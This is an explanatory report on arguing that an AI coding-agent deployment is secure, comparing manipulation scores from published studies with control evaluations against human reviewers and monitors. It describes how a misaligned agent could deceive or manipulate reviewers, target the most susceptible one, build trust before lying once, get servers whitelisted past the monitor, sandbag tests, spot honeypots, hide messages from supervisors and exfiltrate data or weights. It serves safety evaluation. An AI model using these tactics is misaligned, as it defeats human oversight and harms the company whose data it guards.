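# Control evaluations with human overseers, and manipulation scores, as evidence that an AI deployment is secure

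## The security claim and the two kinds of evidence for it

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files, run commands and send messages. AI companies use agents for their own programming and research, which puts the agents close to confidential data and to the employees who guard it. Many of the agents' failures are ordinary errors, but another worry is that training has left a model with goals its developer did not intend, and that the model pursues them in secret. Researchers call such a model misaligned.

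*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes two ways a misaligned agent could do damage from inside a company. It could write a hidden flaw into the company's code and exploit it later, or it could deceive, persuade, bribe or threaten staff until someone hands over data or widens its access. Nobody can yet establish with confidence that a capable model has no misaligned goals, so a developer that wants to deploy one needs evidence that serious harm would not follow even if the model had them.

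One kind of evidence is a manipulation score, which measures how often a model tries to manipulate people, or how much it changes their beliefs or actions, separately from any system for supervising the model. The other kind comes from a control evaluation, in which a red team plays the attacker with whatever tools it needs. The team uses the model to try to defeat the whole supervision system, including the people who review the model's work.

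### A coding agent and the claim about it

Suppose a company deploys a coding agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, such as editing a file, running a command or sending a request to another machine. An automated monitor reads the actions and flags some as suspicious. Human reviewers check the flagged actions as they happen, and human auditors later read a sample of the rest. Both groups are human overseers. The oversight procedure consists of the monitor, the human checks, the agent's permissions and the company's planned responses to an alarm.

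The company wants to claim that the chance of an undetected transfer of confidential data over three months is below 1%. This is a security claim, meaning a statement that a given system, deployed in a given way for a given time, has at most a stated chance of a stated harm. Changing any of these five parts makes a new claim that needs its own support.

| Part | In the example | A change that makes a new claim |
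|---|---|---|
| System | The agent, its tools and the oversight procedure | A new version of the model or the monitor |
| Conditions of use | Programming work inside the company, 10,000 actions a day | Twice the actions with the same number of reviewers |
| Harm | An undetected transfer of confidential data | Any transfer, detected or not |
| Period | Three months | A year |
| Accepted probability | Below 1% | One in a million |

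In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) build claims about catastrophes from much the same parts, using a probability of 0.1% as an example. They count both the software and the people who review a model's output as part of the system.

A security claim must name a harm, a setting, a period and a probability. "The model is safe" names none of these, so it is hard to say what test result would count against it. The claim should also be about the deployment rather than the model alone, because the same coding model may be harmless on a machine with no network connection but a serious hazard when it has the password to the customer database. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, traces risk to the interaction of software, hardware and governance, and warns against judging the whole from a test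 of one component. It also recommends that each audit finding state its assumptions and stop applying when they no longer hold. Developers do leave parts of the claim open in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that an argument Google DeepMind had published about one of its models left "severe harm" undefined and was unclear about the system, its environment and the period of validity.

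The word "undetected" limits the claim in the example. If an auditor discovers after a week that the agent has sent out customer records, the transfer doesn't violate the claim, even though the records are gone. A company that cared only about prevention would have to drop the word, and most of its auditors' work would then no longer support the claim.

The probability, for its part, attaches to the whole three months and not to a single action. The agent takes about 900,000 actions in that time. If each of them carried the same independent chance of a hidden transfer, that chance would have to stay below about one in 90 million. But a model that works against its operators has no reason to spread its attempts evenly. It might do honest work for weeks and then attack once, or ten times. Suppose it makes *k* attempts, each of which succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others.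 The claim then requires

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* < 0.01.

For a single attempt, *q* has to be below 1%. For ten attempts it has to be about 0.1% or less, and for a hundred about 0.01%. To support the claim, the company therefore needs both a success rate and a reason to believe that the number of attempts is limited.

A limit of 1% in three months, or roughly 4% a year, is lax. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of a limit of one in a million per year for a graver harm, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model) to a server outside the company. That limit is about 40,000 times stricter. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators accept lower probabilities for worse outcomes, an approach they take from aviation.

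### Safety cases

Other industries have long used safety cases to argue such claims. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024.

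The writer of a safety case divides the top claim into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence. For the coding agent, the first division could be by route of attack. The agent could get data out by technical means that nobody notices, or by manipulating an employee. The chance of harm is at most the sum of the chances of the two routes succeeding, so the company might allow half a percentage point for each. Dassanayake and colleagues propose a similar division for the theft of model weights, because a developer that considers only the technical route may overlook manipulation.

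Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In older industries, work on a safety case begins when the system is designed and ends when it goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written about whether to deploy a finished model, and have argued that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are one part of the evidence for its safety. The objection is fair and applies to the coding agent. A test before launch cannot by itself show that the deployment will stay secure after the company replaces the monitor in the second month, or after reviewers get used to approving.

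A further difference, which Feakins and colleagues mention only in passing, is that engineers have historically kept safety cases separate from security cases. A misaligned agent, unlike a worn cable, might study the inspection schedule and choose the action and time at which inspection is weakest. Failure rates from ordinary use are weak evidence of how such an agent would behave, so the evidence has to come from tests in which somebody is trying to make the system fail.

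### Inability, control and trustworthiness

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments available to a developer into four kinds, which they illustrate with a diamond and a robber. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness). In the fourth kind, deference, the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety. The counterpart is an AI adviser whose judgement people have reason to trust. Dassanayake and colleagues apply the first three kinds to manipulation.

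An **inability argument** is an argument that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. In Clymer and colleagues' version, a red team first lists the ways the model could cause the harm if all restrictions were removed. Trying these strategies out would be dangerous, so the team devises proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that any model capable of the strategies could also complete. If the model fails the tasks even after extra training on worked examples, the developer infers that it could not carry out the strategies either. This inference holds only if the red team has thought of the strategies a real attacker would find, and if the model stays incapable throughout the deployment, even as it learns and people build better software around it.

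Dassanayake and colleagues hold that realistic tests of manipulation require human participants. Their example of a sufficient result is 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts on each task. By the arithmetic above, a rate of 0.1% is compatible with the coding-agent claim only if the agent makes at most ten attempts in three months, even if manipulation is the only route and the rate is the same in deployment as in the test. A developer can also argue indirectly, by showing that the model lacks a skill that manipulation requires, such as planning over many steps or working out what other people believe and want. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this argument generally weaker because it also assumes that the list of skills covers every way of mounting an attack.

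Either way, the result is only as reliable as the elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Developers usually train their models to refuse to manipulate people, so testers may have to use a version without that training, or train the model to manipulate. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test, is harder to deal with because, as Dassanayake and colleagues point out, a model that misleads its testers about its skill at manipulation is already manipulating them. This makes the test least reliable for the models that developers have most reason to fear.

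In a **control argument**, the developer argues that the oversight procedure would stop the harm even if the model tried to cause it. The developer grants that the model may be capable and hostile, and treats it as an untrusted model, which means assuming for the test that it might deliberately work against its operators. This assumption implies no finding about the model's goals. The main evidence is a control evaluation, in which a red team tries to make an untrusted model cause a stand-in for harm despite the oversight procedure. For the coding agent, the stand-in could be sending a planted file of invented customer records to a server that the red team owns.

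*A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, works through a very similar case, in which an agent inside an AI company must not leak sensitive information. The argument depends on the red team having drawn out the model's full ability to steal data, and on the control measures working at least as well in deployment as they did in the test. The developer must also extrapolate cautiously from the test results to a probability for the deployment. When people take part in the test, Dassanayake and colleagues add the demanding condition that the participants who stand in for employees must be at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee. Clymer and colleagues note that all of this assumes the model's weights are secure, because a thief could run the model without oversight.

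A trustworthiness argument is an argument that the model would not cause the harm although it could. It needs evidence about what the model does when it has the chance. Testers can set up a honeypot, a simulated situation in which the model has both an opportunity and a motive to misbehave, and see whether it does. They can also check training records for signs that manipulative behaviour became rarer. Dassanayake and colleagues consider both insufficient for highly capable models, because a model that recognises a honeypot can behave well until the test ends, and a model that knows it is in training can hide a manipulative tendency that it still has.

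Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the arguments in this order as models improve. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought that inability could still be enough to support a safety case for the systems of that time, but each later model needs its own tests. Control arguments weaken when a model can devise attacks that the red team would not think of.

### Where each kind of evidence fits

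A manipulation score mainly supports the inability argument, because an agent that can hardly change anyone's mind will hardly talk a reviewer into approving a transfer. Scores that measure effect support it most directly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's researchers counted manipulative cues separately from changes in belief and behaviour. A count of how often a model tries to manipulate is closer to evidence of trustworthiness and shares the weaknesses of that argument.

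A control evaluation provides evidence for the control argument by testing the agent and the oversight procedure together. It can therefore support a different conclusion from a manipulation score for the same model. A very persuasive agent may fail to get past reviewers who see only code and never exchange messages with it. An unpersuasive agent may still hide a transfer in a routine change that the monitor does not flag and the auditors do not sample. The company with the coding agent needs to know how strongly a low manipulation score would support the claim of "below 1% in three months", and how much more support it would gain if a red team attacked the whole procedure and failed.

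## What manipulation scores measure

Suppose a tester tells the company's coding agent to get a reviewer to approve a change she should reject. The tester could record whether the agent tries or refuses. If it tries, the tester could count how many of its messages contain a manipulative tactic, such as an invented deadline. Or the tester could check whether the reviewer approves the change more often than she would after reading it alone. Researchers have published all three as measures of manipulation, but they measure different things: willingness to try, frequency of manipulative tactics, and success. A model can score high on one and low on another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is a convenient example because researchers have measured it in all three ways.

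### Willingness to attempt

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures a model's willingness to attempt persuasion. The tester tells a model to persuade a user to accept a statement. The statements range from "cake is better than pie" to calls to join a terrorist group. A second model plays the user. In the public version, Inspect Evals' *APE*, a third model scores each message for attempts at persuasion and a fourth checks for refusals. The test cannot show whether the arguments would convince a person, because no humans take part.

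In 2025 the leading models almost always attempted persuasion on conspiracy theories. On plainly harmful topics, even the most cautious model did so in about a quarter of cases. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made an attempt in fewer than 10% of the harmful cases. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

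The Gemini figure depends heavily on how the tester runs the model. The standard prompt mentions a research study and tells the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro made an attempt in 75% of the harmful cases. Its rate was about 90% at the low reasoning setting, where the model reasons only briefly before answering, and about 25% at the high setting. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings.

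Scores also vary by topic. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two most cautious models in the test, scored near zero on terrorism and violence but refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control. Undermining human control is the tested topic closest to an attack on an oversight procedure, so the near-zero scores are poor evidence about what these models would write to a reviewer.

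This test measures whether a model obeys someone else's harmful request, but the worry behind the security claim is that a misaligned agent would mislead a reviewer without being asked. Kowal and colleagues also point out that nobody can ethically test whether models succeed at persuading people on extreme topics, since that would mean trying to talk real people into violence. They infer that success is possible from experiments in which models changed people's minds about vaccination, voting and conspiracy theories.

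### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured cues and success for Gemini 3 Pro, using safer topics and real people. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three domains (public policy, finance and health). They recruited 10,101 participants from crowdwork platforms, which pay people small sums for online tasks.

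Each participant began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the question might be whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

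The researchers then randomly split the participants into three groups of roughly equal size. Two groups chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving the participant towards one side. For one of these groups, the researchers also instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive the participant or make up information. The third group read information cards instead of chatting with an AI model.

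The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments compare a slanted conversation with slanted reading. A result of "no difference" means that the chatbot did no better than the cards, though it may still have influenced participants.

Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again, and the researchers offered them two chances to act on it. The free option was to sign a petition or ask to talk to a financial or health adviser. Participants could also donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 on their investment plan, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

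Akbulut and colleagues counted changes of belief differently depending on where participants started. Participants who began neutral or on the model's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. Those who began on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Neither measure separates honest argument from manipulation, which the researchers define as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. A participant persuaded by a sound argument counts the same as one who gave in to fear, so they call the result persuasive efficacy.

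### How much the model changed

The study reports success as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 participants strengthened their belief after talking to the model that had instructions to manipulate, and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing the unrounded odds gives an odds ratio of 4.76. The shares who strengthened their belief were 49% and 17%, so the outcome was about 2.9 times as common with the model, not 4.76 times.

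The table gives the odds ratio for every outcome relative to the cards. The number before each slash is for the model instructed to manipulate, and the number after it is for the model given only the covert goal. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval includes 1, which means the data are compatible with no difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
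|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Free action | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Action that cost money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

In policy and finance, the model affected beliefs more than behaviour. The clearest effect on spending was in finance, where 62% of participants staked money after talking to the model when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In health, the model had little effect. When it was given only the covert goal, it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did (50% against 58%).

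Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on medical topics made it a duller conversation partner, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful in the health domain. They also suggest that the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing. In the raw counts, the cards alone strengthened beliefs in 58% of the health participants to whom the measure applied, but in only 17% of those in finance. The model instructed to manipulate strengthened beliefs in 59% in health, 56% in policy and 49% in finance. On this measure, health has the lowest odds ratio of the three domains but the highest raw share. An odds ratio measures what the conversation added to a particular set of cards, so a developer can't compare ratios across domains, or set a limit on them, without also looking at the cards.

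The countries differed on every outcome in every domain. India differed from the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the UK-US comparisons showed no significant difference. In health and policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act and to spend. These comparisons pool participants who talked to the model with those who read the cards, so they don't isolate a difference in susceptibility to AI. They do show that populations respond differently to slanted material in general, which is reason enough not to assume a British result applies to Indian staff.

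### Cue frequency and its link to success

To count cues, the researchers had an AI judge check every reply from the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform, and "othering" (blaming or disparaging an out-group). The judge found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Even at the lower rate, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one cue if cues occurred independently across replies.

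But the extra cues had very little effect. In the policy experiments, none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two chat groups. When the model was instructed to manipulate, 40% of participants signed the petition, compared with 39% when it was not. About 15% of each group donated.

The instruction did make some difference in finance, where it raised the share of strengthened beliefs from 42% to 49%, and in health, where it raised both belief measures. It is unclear whether cues caused these increases, because the researchers had checked their judge only on policy conversations and counted cues only there.

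Within the policy conversations, participants who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while those who encountered othering or attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them were more likely to. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations, and causation could run the other way if the model used fear or guilt mainly with participants who were already resisting. Even so, Akbulut and colleagues are right to conclude that cue frequency does not consistently predict success, and that testers have to measure the two separately.

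Cue counts also depend on the reliability of the AI judge. It agreed with outside experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set of harder cases its accuracy against two human raters was only 57%. On a small sample of the hard cases, agreement between experts and lay raters was no better than chance, and agreement between experts and the AI judge was only slightly better. The 30.3% is therefore one judge's reading of a vague category, and it is more useful for comparing two conditions than as an absolute rate.

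A count also misses any tactic that isn't on its list. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), an experiment with 120 participants, appeals to authority had the strongest effect on behaviour, and people recovered from them most slowly. Authority is not among Google DeepMind's eight cues. It is an obvious tactic for the coding agent, which could say that the security team has already approved a change without using fear, guilt or a deadline.

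*CogManip* (2026) extends the counting to 13 models, 1,000 scenarios and 15 strategies, again with an AI judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek v3.2 scored significantly higher than the other nine. All four rank high for general ability, which suggests that more capable models manipulate more. GPT-5.4 is an exception, since it ranks second for general ability among the models compared but falls outside the high-scoring group. The benchmark does not measure whether the manipulation changes a person's mind.

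### Success scores published with new models

Developers have begun to publish manipulation results when they release a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compared the new model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using an earlier version of the same method and 610 participants in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often but was not significantly more successful. The company's threshold for dangerous manipulation capability depends on success.

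Kowal and colleagues object that the experiment was too small to be conclusive. On one measure, the odds of a change in belief were more than twice as high with the new model as with the old one, but the margins of error spanned almost the whole chart. They think Gemini 3 Pro is most likely more effective, but the experiment produced too little data to confirm that or rule it out. A developer that wants to rely on "no significant increase" should say how large an increase the experiment could have detected.

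Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for the model, which is the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the company's alert threshold. In the nine experiments, however, Gemini 3 Pro's odds ratio reached 4.76 in finance and no more than 2.10 in policy. The maximum evidently depends on which domains and measures the testers include.

xAI used no human participants at all. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a game in which the model has 15 turns to get another AI model to say a codeword without saying it first. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI describes the game as a particularly simple benchmark and concludes from the poor result that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. The game does measure success, but against a small AI model and in a task unlike anything an employee does. A low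 win rate could also come from a model that was not trying.

### Whether one test predicts another

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) found little evidence that a single good test would identify the models that manipulate least. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, they ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through 13,590 scenarios in six environments.

In the sales environment, a scripted buyer asks five factual questions about a product, and the score is the share of answers that are false or misleading. In bargaining, the score is how often the model overstates what a resource is worth to it by more than 10%. In three other environments, the model argues the false side of a debate before three AI jurors, decides how much to contribute to a village's common pool, and rates candidates on a committee while secretly affiliated with one of them. In a sixth environment,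 added later to check the conclusions drawn from the first five, the model sorts a manager's inbox under a hidden instruction to play down one topic.

The researchers ranked the models in each of the first five environments, using the runs in which the instructions permitted manipulation. They then compared the rankings two at a time. The mean Spearman rank correlation over the ten pairs was 0.055. This statistic is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For six models without ties it is

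ρ = 1 − Σ*d*²/35,

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an invented example, in which rank 1 is the most manipulative.

| Model | Rank in sales | Rank in bargaining | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 34, so ρ is 1 − 34/35, or about 0.03. A company that tested only sales would reject model B, which is the least manipulative of the six at bargaining, and might well choose model E, which is the second most manipulative.

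The real results contain similar reversals. The model that was most manipulative in debate was the least manipulative in sales. When permitted to manipulate, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 99.7% of its tokens out of the common pool and gave its favoured candidate a 19.7-point advantage on a 20-point scale, but only 19% of its sales answers were false or misleading.

With only six models, chance alone gives a single coefficient a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the individual pairs, which run from −0.60 to 0.55, prove little. The finding rests on the average of 0.055. The environments also don't all measure the same thing. The debate score measures a form of success, how far the jurors moved, while the sales score counts misleading statements. A player can exploit the common pool without making any false statement. Some of the disagreement would therefore remain even if each model had a stable tendency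 to mislead. Either way, the company can't assume that a ranking from a published test will hold for its own use of the model.

Zaman and colleagues also varied the instructions, the incentives and the difficulty of each task. Instructions and incentives had the largest effect in tasks such as bargaining and the common pool, where the models manipulated through their own actions and commitments. In sales, where manipulation meant misstating facts, the largest effect came from how much the truth conflicted with the model's goal. The models misled buyers mainly about bad products, so testers who varied only the prompt would have missed most of the variation in the sales task.

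The inbox task is the most similar to the coding agent's situation, because an agent that hides messages controls what its supervisor sees. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost nothing, whatever its instructions. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, hid about a fifth of the important messages on the chosen topic even when instructed never to let the topic affect its decisions.

### Who the targets are

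The targets in Zaman and colleagues' environments, the attempt tests and the codeword game are AI models or scripts. Simulated people are cheap, and testers can expose them to anything, but the model behaves differently with them than with real people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was given only the covert goal.

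The participants in the nine experiments were crowdworkers who each had one short chat with the model, about a policy or about a fund or supplement they had never heard of. They had no particular reason to be suspicious, and the researchers forbade them to leave the browser window, to stop them looking up the invented organisations. A reviewer at the company, by contrast, can read the code and the logs, ask a colleague, and follow a written rule about what needs a second approval.

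Aids of this kind can greatly change the result. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who talked to a manipulative agent moved on average 15.3 points out of 100 towards its goal. Those who saw on-screen warnings about its tactics during the conversation moved 3.3 points on average. The same model thus gets a high or low success score depending on what help the target has. Results also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 25 points without the warnings and about 23 with them, so some participants moved much further than the average even with help.

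Real reviewers are not always harder to manipulate than crowdworkers. A reviewer may deal with the same agent every day for months, find it right nearly every time, and come to rely on it. Google DeepMind cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that behaviour in its experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world, and lists the effect of agentic capabilities among the things it has yet to study.

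## What a manipulation score says about security

Suppose the company's coding agent gets a low manipulation score. In a test like Google DeepMind's, it changed hardly more minds than the information cards did. The company would like to conclude that the chance of an undetected transfer of confidential data over three months is below 1%, but to get there it has to make four assumptions:

- Its reviewers and auditors are no easier to influence than the participants in the test.
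- Months of working together give the agent no more influence than one short chat.
- A result about one person carries over to a procedure with several checks.
- The agent has no good way of doing harm without persuading anyone.

If any of these is false, the security claim can be false even though the score is accurate.

### From test participants to colleagues

A score is usually an average over many people, but an agent that can choose whom to approach only has to influence the most susceptible one. Suppose the company has 20 reviewers and the agent's average success rate is 2% per attempt. Every reviewer might give way 2% of the time, or 19 might give way 1% of the time and one 21% of the time. An agent that has worked with all 20 may find out which reviewer is the most susceptible. Dassanayake and colleagues' condition about the most susceptible employee guards against this, but an average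 from crowdworkers does not.

The test also measures a different outcome. It records a shift on an opinion scale or a small donation, while the company needs to know how likely a reviewer is to approve a particular harmful action. That likelihood may be lower than the score suggests, because Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs more than behaviour in the policy and finance experiments, and because a reviewer can check the code. It may also be higher, because a tired reviewer with 40 flagged actions left to read only has to click "approve", which is easier than giving up part of a bonus.

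The test is also a single chat, while the coding agent submits work to the same reviewers for three months. The agent could give accurate explanations for ten weeks, learn which ones each reviewer accepts without checking, and lie once in the eleventh. A short chat does not test this strategy, which relies on the agent's record of honest work rather than on what it writes that day. Time can also work against the agent, because reviewers get to know its habits and its false statements stay in the logs, and a short test cannot show which effect is larger.

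### From one person to the whole procedure

Let *f* be the share of harmful actions that the company's monitor flags for its reviewers. Let *m* be the chance that the agent talks a reviewer into approving a flagged action, and *u* the chance that the auditors miss an unflagged one. If reviewers stop every harmful action that the agent doesn't talk them into approving, an attempt succeeds with probability

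*q* = *fm* + (1 − *f*)*u*.

A manipulation score is at best an estimate of *m*, the probability that the agent persuades a reviewer to approve a harmful action the monitor has flagged. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and auditors miss half of the rest. If *m* is 10%, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 18%. If the agent could never persuade a reviewer, it would still succeed 10% of the time. With a monitor that flags only 20%, the two figures are 42% and 40%, so the agent's skill at persuasion hardly matters. How much a manipulation score tells us about security therefore depends on the rest of the oversight procedure.

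The formula also assumes that persuasion affects only the approval of single actions, which may not be true. If the agent persuades a reviewer to add an outside server to the monitor's list of approved addresses, it lowers *f* for every later transfer. A reviewer who would refuse every suspicious transfer might still agree to this request because it looks like routine maintenance.

### From persuasion to every route

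Even a perfect estimate of the risk from persuasion covers only part of the company's claim. Suppose that over three months the chance of harm through persuasion is 0.01, the chance of harm by any other route is 0.20, and the two are independent. The chance that neither happens is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, so the chance of harm is 0.208. Even if the company eliminated the risk from persuasion, the chance of harm would be 0.20, or 20 times the claim's limit of 0.01.

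The table compares this with a company that has closed most of the other routes.

| Harm through persuasion | Harm by any other route | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.208 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the lower half of the table, whether the company meets its 1% limit depends on persuasion. A low manipulation score is therefore most useful to a company that already has strong evidence about everything else.

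The first total depends little on whether the two kinds of harm are independent. It would be 0.21 if they never occurred together, and 0.20 if persuasion succeeded only when another route did too. How the company sorts attacks that combine persuasion with another route matters more. An example is a technical theft that starts with a reviewer granting extra access. If the company counts such attacks among the other routes, it will underestimate what it could gain by protecting its reviewers.

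Some real attacks have needed little or no persuasion. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents relied on exposed credentials and software flaws, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

### How developers turn scores into thresholds

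AI companies mostly use manipulation scores to draw a different inference. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's rules for severe risks, defines "critical capability levels", each of which is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in the ways the company thinks most likely. The level for manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in version 3.0, describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be enough that additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. The company calls this level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

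The definition contains no number, so the company needs a way to turn a score into a decision. It sets an alert threshold below the critical level, low enough to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If testers find that a model crosses the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. The response is usually to add safeguards, but if the experts find that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, they may adjust the alert threshold instead. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, the company relies on an inability argument, treating the risk as acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute much to severe harm.

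Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro's results did not come near the alert threshold. The model used manipulative cues more often, but this did not count against it because the company relies mainly on whether manipulation succeeds.

That choice makes sense because the level concerns large-scale misuse. Google DeepMind defines misuse as people using a model's capabilities to cause harm, for example by running a mass influence campaign. If someone orders the model to manipulate people, whether it is inclined to do so matters less than how well it succeeds. The participants are also closer to the likely victims, who are members of the public rather than trained reviewers.

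A misaligned agent that misleads its reviewer is a different problem, because nobody has ordered it to manipulate, so its inclination matters as well as its skill. The loss of one company's customer records would also probably not count as severe harm under the framework. If a model did reach the manipulation level, the framework would require safeguards on its use only for external deployment. Google could keep using an agent like the one in the example internally under the existing rules, but it would still have to check that the model's weights were adequately protected against theft.

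The framework covers misaligned agents under a separate heading. It sets a lower "tracked" level for stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use relevant facts about the deployment). When a model reaches this level, the company periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including in high-risk internal uses. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of the research organisation GovAI, says that the definition of this level is notably vague and that it is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached it. The critique also objects that the framework does not say who can block a deployment.

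The Gemini 3 Pro report shows how the two headings work in practice. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind still considered severe harm very unlikely because the model had solved only one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. The company therefore relied on those tests, not the manipulation score, to assess the threat closest to the one in this example.

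Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon with a safety report. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. These thresholds also cover weapons, hacking and AI research, so this alone does not show that Argon is more manipulative than its predecessors. Mowshowitz also reports that Argon is much more often aware that it is being tested, which makes any low score harder to interpret.

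Other developers treat persuasion differently. xAI assesses it as a "dual-use" capability alongside weapons and hacking, and covers loss of control in a separate part of its report. OpenAI decided in April 2025 to stop assessing models for persuasion before release and to monitor for manipulation afterwards, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Such monitoring may catch a propaganda campaign, but it gives a company no evidence before it deploys an agent. According to the GovAI critique, Anthropic has committed to publishing reports on the overall risk from its models, with outside review under certain conditions. Such a report is closer in form to a security claim than a threshold for a single capability is, because it covers total risk.

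### An outside review of a similar argument

Developers seldom let outsiders check the whole argument from test results to a conclusion about safety. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues checked one such argument using only published material. In that safety case, published in 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend.

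Phuong and colleagues claim that a misaligned model needs both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. They infer from Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results on test tasks that it lacks at least one of the two. In one stealth task, the model plays a customer-support agent that can work faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In one awareness task, the model has to notice that a setting limits the length of its answers and change it.

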